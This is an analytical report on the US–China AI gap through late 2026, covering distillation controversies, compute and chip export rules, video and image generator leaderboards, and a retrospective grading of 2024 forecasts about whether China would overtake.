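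$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The teacher's next token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student assigns it a probability of 10%, and 0.1 if the student assigns it 90%.

This can take much less compute than learning by trial and error. In DeepSeek's R1 recipe, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. A teacher model's solution gives it a correct example straight away, with a target for every token.

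Developers openly train models on the outputs of their own other models. DeepSeek used R1 to improve V3, and it also published smaller models that it made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The controversy is about training on the outputs of a competitor's closed model, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict.

The evidence that Chinese developers trained models on rivals' outputs in 2024 is weak. Some users reported that DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT, according to a TIME article reproduced on SemiWiki. Training on ChatGPT's answers would produce this behavior, but so could training on the web, which contains a lot of text copied from ChatGPT. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't simply collect it to train R1.

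The evidence from 2026 is much stronger. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to make up for the shortage of chips. This shows that the practice is widespread, but not how much any particular leading model owes to it.

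The White House accused China in April 2026 of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In September three American security agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Beijing called the accusations baseless, but Reuters reported that in July talks with American officials, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. Laboratories everywhere do use it, but the American complaint concerns its scale and the use of competitors' models without permission.

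#### How much of the catching up it explains

An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Lennart Heim, who studies AI computing, told TIME he would expect a bigger gap without it. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told DW that Kimi K3's success was largely due to talent, infrastructure and resources.

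None of them put a number on it, and nobody could without access to the developers' training data. The timing of releases doesn't settle the matter either. Chinese models have been some months behind, which is consistent with distillation because a developer can't begin until the teacher model is available. The lag is also consistent with developers reading about American advances and working out for themselves how to repeat them.

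There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories can do more than copy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics by being rewarded for correct answers, without being given solutions to imitate at that stage. But it was built on the pretrained version of V3, which may have learned from some text on the web written by American models.

Distillation changes what a benchmark score shows about a model's developer. A model that scores 80% on questions it has never seen can do that work, and a customer need not care where its training data came from. But the score is weaker evidence that the developer could have reached 80% without the teacher model, or could keep improving if American companies cut off access. Distillation also makes comparisons of compute misleading, because the estimate for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Part of the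 model's apparent efficiency may therefore be American computing that its developer did not have to pay for.

Neaher compared distillation with schools that teach pupils to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. This would help explain why Chinese models do worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones, although training aimed at public benchmarks would have the same effect.

### The compute gap in late 2026

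The gap in computing power is now far wider than the gap in scores. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

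Single sites differ even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. This is 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The largest site in August 2024 had almost exactly Horinger's computing power, which puts Horinger about 27 months behind the largest site.

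Huawei is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. AI chips need fast, stacked memory to keep them supplied with data. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about a hundred times.

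Large imports could change this. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. But the two governments' rules hinder such sales. The United States requires Chinese buyers to use the H200 only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

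Chinese companies could get around the shortage by renting American chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling don't include these rentals. Counting only the chips in China could therefore greatly understate the computing power available to a Chinese laboratory.

A new American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts such rentals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is 12 million units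 of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, little more than a third of the cluster that trained V3.

The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, which makes it harder to stay below the limit by splitting a job between sites. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

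No model released so far can show the rule's effect. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. If every Chinese laboratory went from releasing every six months to every twelve, all on the same schedule, the average lag would grow by about three months, because the lag increases each day until a better Chinese model comes out.

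## Image and video generation

The best Chinese text models of 2024 were months behind the best American ones, but from September until early December the highest-rated publicly available video generator was Kling 1.5, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. Western companies held all the top places in still images. China led in video partly because American laboratories had shown systems without releasing them, so its lead was weaker evidence of technical strength than it seemed at the time.

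### From noise to a picture

The main video generators of 2024, and many of the image generators, were diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture. In training, a separate network first compresses a real picture or clip. Meta's video model Movie Gen, described in *Movie Gen* (2024), shrinks a clip eightfold in height, width and time, leaving one position for every 512 in the original. The training program then mixes the compressed clip with noise, and the main network learns how to recover the clip from the mixture and a caption.

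Movie Gen and Tencent's HunyuanVideo use a version called flow matching. If *x* is the compressed clip and *ε* is pure noise, the mixture at time *t* is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,\varepsilon + t\,x$$

where *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the finished clip). The network sees the mixture, the time and the caption *c*, and predicts the direction from the noise to the clip. Training reduces the error

$$L = \lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x - \varepsilon) \rVert^2$$

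To make a new clip, the system starts from fresh noise and moves in small steps in the direction the network predicts. If one number in the noise is −1 and the network predicts a direction of +4, ten equal steps of 0.4 bring it to 3. In practice the prediction changes along the way. Movie Gen takes 50 steps and makes the early ones very small, because most of the change happens at the start. A decoder then turns the compressed result back into video.

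Video is harder to generate than still images because people and objects have to stay the same from frame to frame and move believably. *Generative Video Takes Off*, a news article on the state of the field at the end of 2024, explains that keeping frames consistent took so much computing that clips had to be short. OpenAI's Sora could take 10 to 20 minutes to produce three seconds of video.

### How people judge the results

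Generated images and video have no correct answer, so most comparisons depend on human opinion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs leaderboards for both, where visitors vote on outputs without knowing which model made each one. It turns the votes into ratings much as Chatbot Arena does. By mid-December 2024 it had collected 1.6 million votes on images and more than 200,000 on video.

Paid raters can follow detailed instructions and judge a video's motion separately from its beauty, but the company that hires them usually makes one of the models being compared.

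Automatic tests cost less than human comparisons. VBench, a widely used suite, scores 16 aspects of a video, including flicker, smoothness of motion and whether the right objects appear. These aspects can conflict, since a clip in which almost nothing moves will score well for smoothness and consistency but badly for the amount of movement. Meta's researchers found that two older automatic measures did not track human judgements of video quality at all. They also warned that scoring programs may match single frames to the prompt but miss how an action unfolds. Human comparisons are therefore better evidence, although they share some weaknesses with votes on chatbots, including that developers can test models anonymously. The German company Black Forest Labs entered its FLUX1.1 image model on the Artificial Analysis board under the name "Blueberry" before launching it.

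### Sora's ten months

OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024 with sample clips up to a minute long, and nothing then available to the public was comparable. By the time OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, several companies had competing products.

| 2024 | System | Developer | Country | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Sora | OpenAI | US | watch samples |
| April | Vidu | Shengshu | China | watch samples, use it from late July |
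| June | Kling | Kuaishou | China | use it |
| June | Dream Machine | Luma Labs | US | use it |
| June | Gen-3 Alpha | Runway | US | use it |
| September | Hailuo | MiniMax | China | use it |
| September | Kling 1.5 | Kuaishou | China | use it |
| October | Movie Gen | Meta | US | watch samples |
| December | HunyuanVideo | Tencent | China | download it |
| December | Sora Turbo | OpenAI | US | use it |
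| December | Veo 2 | Google | US | apply for limited access |

Kling became well known partly because people could use it immediately. Air Street Press, an investment firm's publication, recalled that so many people wanted to try Luma's Dream Machine that the company had to set up a queue. Kling's videos also followed users' prompts and had believable physics.

Kling had several advantages over Sora because people could use it, while Sora then existed only as samples chosen by OpenAI. Users could test Kling with their own prompts, and they got a better version in September.

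Showing only the best clips also makes a system look better than it usually is. If the quality of clips from one prompt follows a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 100 about 2.5. OpenAI presumably chose its best samples, but Kling's users also shared their favourites, and thousands of users make far more attempts than one company's staff. Comparing the most popular Kling clips with OpenAI's samples therefore could not show which system was better.

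The version of Sora that customers got in December was Sora Turbo, which OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) describes as much faster than the February version. It made clips of up to 20 seconds. OpenAI conceded that it often got physics wrong and struggled with long, complex actions. Willison (2024) reported in *Sora* that, in a first test, a pelican on a bicycle changed into one riding the other way halfway through the clip. Subscribers to the $20 plan could make up to 50 low-resolution videos a month.

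The high cost of running Sora probably explains part of the ten-month delay. OpenAI said in December that it was still working to make the technology affordable. It also blocked sexual deepfakes and limited uploads showing people, which suggests fear of misuse was another reason. As with o3, OpenAI demonstrated Sora long before it could sell the version it had shown.

### Whether Vidu matched Sora

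Vidu was the first Chinese system whose developers claimed to have caught up. Their paper, *Vidu* (2024), called it "on par with Sora" in both its summary and its conclusion. Since they could not run Sora, they gave Vidu the prompts OpenAI had published with its Sora samples. The paper prints still frames from two of the resulting pairs of videos, one of a stack of old televisions and one of a car on a dirt road. It reports no ratings by independent judges, and when discussing these pairs, it says only that the two systems are comparable "to some extent".

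Commenters on web forums disagreed about Vidu's samples. Some called it a Chinese Sora. Others thought its clips were clearly worse than Sora's, and complained that too many showed a camera moving across a scene where little happened, which is easy to generate.

The paper had described high-definition clips of up to 16 seconds, but the public service that opened in July made clips of four or eight seconds at 688 by 384 pixels, with an option to enlarge them afterwards. *The Dawn of Video Generation* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study led by Tencent researchers, tested 13 video models on more than 700 prompts and published over 8,000 unselected clips. It found that Vidu tended to produce large, fast movements. In a test of human motion, Vidu failed to keep the person's appearance consistent or the limbs natural. The critics were right to doubt the claim, although they had predicted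 a different weakness. Zeng and colleagues thought Gen-3, Kling 1.5 and Hailuo were the best at making video from text, but they left out Sora because they could not test it.

### Two tests by competitors

Meta published the most detailed comparison of 2024 in October, when it presented Movie Gen. Raters saw two clips side by side and chose a winner or declared a tie. A majority of three raters decided each comparison, or of six for realism and beauty. Meta compared Movie Gen with Kling 1.5, Gen-3 and Dream Machine on 1,003 of its own prompts, without hand-picking the clips. For Sora, it had to use OpenAI's published samples, which were probably hand-picked, so its staff chose the best of five Movie Gen clips for each prompt to compensate.

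The table gives Movie Gen's net win rate, which is its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. If it won 60% of comparisons, lost 25% and tied the rest, the figure would be +35.

| Judged on | Kling 1.5 | Sora samples | Gen-3 | Dream Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +3.9 | +8.2 | +35.0 | +60.6 |
| Consistency between frames | +13.5 | +8.2 | +33.1 | +42.1 |
| Amount of motion | −10.0 | +8.9 | −1.7 | +23.6 |
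| Match to the prompt | −2.0 | +17.7 | +10.5 | +12.2 |
| Realism | +37.1 | +11.6 | +48.5 | +61.8 |

Movie Gen's overall result against Kling was within one standard deviation of zero, so Meta counted it as a draw. But the "overall" question covered only consistency and motion, and raters found Movie Gen's clips much more realistic than Kling's. Kling won on the amount of motion, though Meta's definition of that measure includes distorted movement.

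Meta had an interest in making Movie Gen look good, which makes the draw with Kling more believable. The paper's figures put Kling, a Chinese product, far ahead of the two American ones that customers could use at the time. They are less useful for ranking Kling against Sora, because Meta used different prompts and selection rules for the two. Movie Gen beat Sora's samples on realism by less than it beat Kling's, which suggests that Sora's looked more lifelike, but OpenAI had chosen both the samples and the prompts.

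Tencent ran its own test for *HunyuanVideo* (2024), with 1,533 prompts, one attempt at each and 60 professional raters. It compared its model with five others and hid the names of the Chinese ones. Some of the results, in per cent:

| System | Match to the prompt | Motion | Visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 61.8 | 66.5 | 95.7 | 41.3 |
| Chinese rival A | 62.6 | 61.7 | 95.6 | 37.7 |
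| Chinese rival B | 60.1 | 62.9 | 97.7 | 37.5 |
| Gen-3 Alpha | 47.7 | 54.7 | 97.5 | 27.4 |
| Dream Machine 1.6 | 57.6 | 44.2 | 94.1 | 24.8 |
| Chinese rival C | 48.4 | 47.2 | 96.3 | 24.6 |

Tencent does not explain the overall score, but it looks like the share of clips that passed on all three counts. For HunyuanVideo, multiplying the three shares gives 39%, close to the 41.3% in the table, and the other rows fit about as well. The systems scored similarly on visual quality, so nearly all the difference came from motion and following the prompt. With this many prompts, chance moves an overall score by a little over one point. HunyuanVideo's lead over its closest Chinese rival was therefore barely larger than chance would easily explain, but the best three Chinese systems were clearly ahead of Gen-3.

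Independent voters confirmed the order of the countries but not Tencent's first place. These were the five highest-rated video systems on the Artificial Analysis board on 16 December 2024:

| System | Developer | Country | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora | OpenAI | US | 1,147 |
| Kling 1.5 | Kuaishou | China | 1,129 |
| Hailuo | MiniMax | China | 1,101 |
| HunyuanVideo | Tencent | China | 1,071 |
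| Mochi 1 | Genmo | US | 1,064 |

On the usual rating scale, Sora's 18-point lead means voters would prefer it to Kling 1.5 about 53% of the time. Sora had been out for only a week, so its rating was less certain than Kling's. Voters would prefer the next-best American system, Mochi 1, to Kling 1.5 41% of the time.

Google announced Veo 2 on the day of this ranking, too late to be included. Later votes suggest that it was better than Sora. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces Arena's ratings from February 2026, lists Veo 2 at 1,165 points and Sora at 1,071, which implies that Veo 2 would beat Sora about 63% of the time. American companies therefore had a clearer lead in video by the end of December 2024 than the mid-month ranking showed, although few people could use Veo 2 yet.

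The Chinese lag in video depends heavily on the starting point. Chinese models were ahead by public release date, because Kling 1.5 came out almost three months before Sora and was nearly as good. If the lag is measured from OpenAI's first Sora samples in February, it was a little under four months if the original Kling matched them, or about seven if Kling 1.5 was the first to do so. Nobody could test which Kling version first matched Sora's February quality. The lag in text at the time was similar to this range of four to seven months.

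### Images in 2024

The leading image generators at the start of 2024 were Midjourney v6 and DALL-E 3, from the American companies Midjourney and OpenAI. Stability AI, a British company, announced Stable Diffusion 3 in February, and Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August. The Chinese companies Tencent and Kuaishou released open-weight models, Hunyuan-DiT in May and Kolors in July.

According to *Image Generators in the Arena*, Midjourney v6 ranked first when Artificial Analysis opened its image leaderboard in 2024. By December the top five systems were all newer, and all were Western: Recraft V3 (1,161 points), two versions of FLUX (1,128 and 1,110), Midjourney v6.1 (1,092) and the Canadian Ideogram v2 (1,088). Stable Diffusion 3 had 1,060 points and DALL-E 3 had 970.

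Hunyuan-DiT and Kolors may never have been on the leaderboard. But China's image generators also had a weaker reputation than its video generators. Meta's researchers included Kling among the best video systems, but they left out Hunyuan-DiT and Kolors when they compared Movie Gen's still images with what they considered the best competitors, FLUX.1, DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Ideogram v2.

Artificial Analysis also ranked text models on 16 December, using their average score on four public tests, so readers can compare its results for text, image and video.

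| Medium | Best Western system | Best Chinese system | Chinese rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | o1, 90 | Qwen2.5-72B, 77 | 8th |
| Video | Sora, 1,147 | Kling 1.5, 1,129 | 2nd |
| Images | Recraft V3, 1,161 | none in the top five | 6th or lower |

Later votes collected by Artificial Analysis help estimate how far Chinese image models lagged behind Western ones. The firm's *Text to Image Leaderboard* from late September 2026 rates 165 entries, going back to 2022, on a single scale. The table matches leading Western models with the first Chinese model on the board to reach the same rating.

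| Western model | Release | Rating | First Chinese model to equal it | Release | Rating | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | Lumina Image v2 | January 2025 | 781 | 16 |
| Midjourney v6 | December 2023 | 874 | ByteDance's Infinity 8B | February 2025 | 874 | 14 |
| FLUX.1 [pro] | August 2024 | 890 | ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 | April 2025 | 959 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1,010 | ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 | September 2025 | 1,028 | 5 |
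| Google's Nano Banana Pro | November 2025 | 1,100 | none by late September 2026 | | | over 10 |

The earlier lags are upper limits, because the leaderboard doesn't include Kolors or the original Hunyuan-DiT. If either had equalled DALL-E 3, the first lag would shrink from 16 months to eight or ten, which is still longer than the lag in text that autumn.

These ratings shift as voters, prompts and opponents change, so small differences mean little. Recraft V3 was 51 points ahead of FLUX.1 [pro] in December 2024 and 22 points behind it in September 2026.

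### Video since 2024

The lead in video generation has changed several times. The Information reported in August 2025 that Chinese models held 14 of the top 20 places on the Artificial Analysis text-to-video leaderboard. ByteDance's models ranked first and third, and Google's ranked second, fourth and sixth. Sora had fallen to tenth, and Gen-3 Alpha was 22nd.

The table compares the best Chinese system with the best Western one, using the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for 2024 and Arena's text-to-video leaderboard after that. The win rates come from the same rating formula as for chatbots.

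| Date | Best Western | Best Chinese | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024 | OpenAI, 1,147 | Kuaishou, 1,129 | West, 53% |
| 12 December 2025 | Google, 1,383 | Alibaba, 1,290 | West, 63% |
| 6 March 2026 | Google, 1,381 | Alibaba, 1,347 | West, 55% |
| 12 May 2026 | Google, 1,372 | ByteDance, 1,457 | China, 62% |
| 1 December 2026 | Google, 1,541 | Kuaishou, 1,505 | West, 55% |

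In December 2025, Google and OpenAI held the top six places in LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025). The best Chinese entry was eighth in March 2026, according to Arena (2026). In May, Arena ranked ByteDance first and Alibaba second, with Google's best model 85 points behind ByteDance's.

Voters on Artificial Analysis also preferred Chinese video models. In June 2026, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211 points on its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,094. HappyHorse led the best Western system by a similar margin when voters judged clips without sound.

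By August, Google had regained the lead in at least one kind of task, animating a still picture. Its Gemini Omni Flash scored 1,365 points on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, 19 more than MiniMax's H3, which anyone can download.

On 1 December 2026, Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led Arena's text-to-video ranking (2026) with 1,541 points. Two earlier Gemini Omni models were next, followed by Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 with 1,505 points. xAI's Grok Imagine Video 1.5 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 tied at 1,487. Seven of the top 15 systems were Chinese. Kling 4.0, dated 3 November, was within six points of the first Gemini Omni Flash, which had been available since August at the latest. That suggests a lag of at least three months, but the lag was not steady, because ByteDance had been well ahead of Google in May and the lead reversed twice in a year.

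### Images since 2024

Chinese image generators improved quickly in 2025 but did not overtake the leaders on these boards. Seedream 4.0 passed GPT Image 1 in September 2025, and two months later Google's Nano Banana Pro raised the top rating again. Alibaba's first Qwen-Image, from August 2025, rated about the same as FLUX.1 [pro], then a year old.

Tencent released Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025. On the Artificial Analysis board, the downloadable version scores 944 and the version on Tencent's cloud service scores 985, both below Seedream 4.0. LMArena's voters seem to have liked Tencent's work more. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) for mid-December ranks Tencent eighth with 1,152 points, the highest of any Chinese developer. OpenAI led with 1,264, which gives it an expected win rate of 66% against Tencent.

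The gap was about the same a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led the Artificial Analysis board with 1,195 points. The best Chinese system, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, was 14th with 1,088, so voters would prefer OpenAI's images about 65% of the time. In Arena's image ranking for art prompts on 29 November 2026, the same OpenAI model had 1,422 points and ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was ninth with 1,307. The eight systems above Seedream all came from OpenAI, Microsoft or xAI.

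Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, from July 2026, scored 12 points below Nano Banana Pro, a difference just small enough that it could be due to chance. If the two are equal, Chinese image models were eight months behind; if not, they were more than ten months behind by late September, and the lag was still growing. Among models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1 was the best in both rankings.

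### Why video was different

#### Data from short-video platforms

Data is the explanation that best fits the contrast between images and video. Air Street Press argued in 2024 that Chinese companies would benefit from huge amounts of user-made video. Kuaishou and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both run short-video platforms. Kuaishou also made the image model Kolors, so the same company was near the top in video but not in images.

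But owning a video platform was neither necessary nor enough. MiniMax and OpenAI had no large video platform, yet in December 2024 voters ranked OpenAI first and MiniMax's Hailuo third. ByteDance had one but didn't show its video models until late September 2024, more than three months after Kling. Western companies also had a supply of video, since Google owns YouTube and Meta owns Instagram. The later dominance of Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou fits the idea that a platform helps, but these companies also have money and computing power.

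#### Copyright

Air Street Press also expected weak copyright protection in China to spare developers there the lawsuits that slow Western developers. This may have helped Chinese video generators, but it should have helped image generators just as much, and those lagged. Weak copyright protection therefore can't explain the difference between video and images on its own.

Copyright can also limit where a Chinese company sells its product. According to the website Mentat, ByteDance suspended the worldwide launch of Seedance 2.0 in March 2026 after Hollywood studios threatened to sue over copied characters. That June, Artificial Analysis still listed no way for programmers to use it. The positions of 2024 had reversed, and the top-rated system was now a Chinese one that most people outside China could hardly try.

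#### Computing power

Some video models needed fewer chips than large text models in 2024. Meta's Movie Gen had 30 billion parameters, while its largest text model, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion. Training Open-Sora 1.2, a small open-weight video model, took 35,000 chip hours, about 1.3% of what DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3. A shortage of chips was therefore less of an obstacle to entering video generation than to building large text models.

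Limited computing was still an obstacle to leading in video generation. Zeng and colleagues found Open-Sora and the other open-weight models clearly worse than the closed ones, and attributed part of the gap to large-scale computing. Meta found that the best model size for a given amount of computing followed almost the same rule as for Llama 3, so media models also gain from larger training runs. Running a video model also takes a lot of computing, as Sora's slow rendering showed. Generating still images takes less computing than generating video, so if low computing needs were the main reason for Chinese success, Chinese models should have been stronger in images than in video.

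#### Priorities in the West

The low priority that the leading American laboratories gave video generation explains more of what happened in 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all shown video systems by October, but Zeng and colleagues could not test any of them. Kling's competitors in the market were small companies such as Runway and Luma. Meta's comparison suggests that at least one of the unreleased American systems was about as good as Kling 1.5 overall and produced more realistic video.

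OpenAI neglected images as well. It took 19 months to follow DALL-E 3 with GPT Image 1, and FLUX.1 [pro] overtook DALL-E 3 by more than 100 points in the meantime. But smaller Western companies such as Black Forest Labs, Midjourney, Ideogram and Recraft were stronger in images than Runway and Luma were in video, which made it harder for Chinese companies to reach the top.

Large American companies took the lead when they released products, with Sora in December 2024, GPT Image 1 in April 2025 and Google's video models later that year. The lead in video did not last, so priority cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI has since withdrawn from the field, and the Sora product was no longer available as of 26 April 2026. *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance*, an investment-research note from Sacra, attributes the withdrawal to OpenAI's preference for coding and business customers, who bring in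 more revenue per chip. This is an outsider's reading, but it fits OpenAI's behaviour since 2024.

### Video was a poor guide to text

Kling's success was not followed by a Chinese lead in text models. OpenAI released o1-preview in the same month as Kling 1.5, and the American lead in text grew. Chinese companies led the video ratings at times in 2025 and 2026, but no Chinese text model has held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

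Individual companies show that making good text models and making good image or video generators are separate skills. Kuaishou had China's best-rated video system in 2024 but none of the country's leading text models. DeepSeek released an image generator, Janus Pro, in January 2025, the same month as R1. Janus Pro ranks 164th of 165 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, below DALL-E 2 from 2022. Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest text models, has no entry there. ByteDance, Alibaba and Google are strong in several media, but this may be due more to their size than to skills that carry over from one medium to another.

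Training methods are one likely reason. Training a model to reason depends on answers that a program can check, and no simple rule determines whether a clip is beautiful or a movement natural. The advance that reopened the gap in text therefore had no direct equivalent in video.

Skill with language may still help a video model follow its prompt. In *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), Tencent rated Google's Veo 3 and four Chinese systems. Veo 3 scored 73.8 for following instructions, while Tencent's own model scored 61.6, the highest of the Chinese systems. Tencent had no reason to favor Google, so the 12-point gap is believable. ByteDance's Seedance Pro scored 68.2 for the beauty of single frames, and Veo 3 scored 68.0. But in Tencent's 2024 test, the best Chinese systems had followed prompts better than Gen-3 and Dream Machine, whose developers were not leading language-model labs.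 The advantage therefore seems specific to Google rather than common to Western video systems.

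## What developers and observers said in 2024, and how it turned out

Kling's launch in June 2024 persuaded some people that China would soon lead in text as well as video. Others had heard such predictions for years and expected Chinese laboratories to stay behind. People in the industry estimated the gap at between a few months and three years. Enough time has now passed to check most of their forecasts.

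### A forecast that China would overtake

In mid-2024, one commenter on a web forum gave a 60% chance that a Chinese language model would top Chatbot Arena by the end of the year, and an 80% chance that people in China would by then have wide access to a video generator better than OpenAI's Sora. The commenter cited a lifelike Kling clip and the Arena's top ten, which included Yi-Large, a model from a year-old company. The commenter reasoned that Chinese companies could copy any Western advance, improve on it and scale it up, as they had with solar panels and electric cars, and that limits on chip sales had failed to stop them.

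The replies were sceptical. One person, who had been hearing for almost a decade that China was about to win in AI, regularly asked for three Chinese results as good as the best Western ones and had received about one convincing answer. Another suspected that Alibaba's Qwen2 was Meta's Llama 3 with a few changes and some training on the benchmarks. The original commenter conceded that Qwen2's scores might be contaminated, but thought it just as likely that Alibaba had built a better model.

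The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts like these. For a forecast with probability *p*, it is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Arena forecast failed and scores 0.36, because the year's best Chinese model entered in sixth place. The video forecast is harder to grade. Kling 1.5 was the best publicly available generator that autumn, but voters slightly preferred the version of Sora that OpenAI released in December. Against that version, the forecast failed and scores 0.64. If the standard is the February samples and Kling 1.5 was better than those, it scores 0.04. The average for the two forecasts is therefore either 0.50, much worse than a coin toss, or 0.20, slightly better. Nobody can settle which is right, because outsiders could never run the February system.

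The commenter also thought a Chinese model would pass GPT-4o on the Arena in about a week. It took about four months, and by then OpenAI had newer versions of GPT-4o.

A longer-term forecast gave a 50% chance that within two years a Chinese company would make chips as good as those from TSMC or Samsung, the leading Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers. That was probably wrong too, since Huawei's AI chips were still well behind Nvidia's in 2026. But Chinese chips had become good enough to train a competitive language model. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the innovation writer Mehran Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without Nvidia hardware.

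### The case that China would keep following

In November 2024, Gwern set out the opposing view and called it an "extreme bear case". Gwern noted that some advanced chips were cheap in Chinese wholesale markets, though they should have been expensive if the chip controls were what held Chinese companies back. Gwern argued that too few people in China wanted to do anything ambitious with them.

Founders whose companies failed could have to repay investors from their own savings. Free open-weight models had pushed profits close to zero, and generative AI fit poorly with the Communist Party's priorities. Under those conditions, a company would rather copy what had already worked than spend heavily on an idea that might not. Gwern concluded that lifting the chip controls would not change much, and that Chinese laboratories would match each Western achievement only after the frontier had moved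 on, so they would always be "just 6 months behind".

"I don't necessarily believe all this too strongly", Gwern wrote, "because China is far away and I don't know any Mandarin." Gwern offered the view as a counterweight to the claim that China was six months behind and about to leap ahead. Both sides therefore accepted roughly the same gap for late 2024 but disagreed about what would happen next.

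The essay gave readers three questions to ask themselves, after six, 12 and 18 months.

#### May 2025: whose research was everyone imitating?

Gwern had described Chinese research as borrowing other people's abilities instead of finding methods that would scale. DeepSeek-R1, released two months after the essay, was a clear counterexample, because DeepSeek published a method that others could scale up, which OpenAI had not done. By May 2025 researchers in many countries were building on R1, often using DeepSeek's group-comparison method, and many of them tried it on Alibaba's Qwen models.

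Gwern also asked whether people would be reading research papers in Mandarin. They weren't, but DeepSeek published the R1 paper in English, so a paper's language is a poor guide to where the work was done.

R1 still fits the essay in one respect, because DeepSeek was following OpenAI's o1. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post written after R1, treats the forum's earlier views as "a case study in failed rationality". One commenter replied that it isn't clear DeepSeek proved Gwern wrong. The commenter is right about the lead, since R1 did not overtake the best American models. In *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, the business professor Ethan Mollick calls R1 a really good model, but not generally better than o1 or Claude.

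On balance, Gwern failed this test, because R1 undermined his explanation that China lagged for lack of risk-takers. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* points out that R1 came from an organisation with a reported 100 to 150 engineers, when most people thought progress depended on ever larger scale. This small Chinese company had taken a large risk, though it relied on a hedge fund's money.

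#### November 2025: where was the best data centre?

It was not in mainland China. Even in late 2026, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had less computing power than xAI's largest site had in September 2024. Gwern passed this test easily, but it measured laboratories' resources rather than what they achieved.

#### May 2026: whose model did people use for the hardest tasks?

Gwern asked whether people would be using a Chinese model for their most demanding work because it was "substantially, undeniably better" than any Western one, and they were not. That month CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Gul, who thinks highly of Chinese AI, wrote in November 2026 that the frontier was largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

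However, the question was an easy test for Gwern, because the answer would still have been no if Chinese models had drawn level with Western ones or even slightly ahead.

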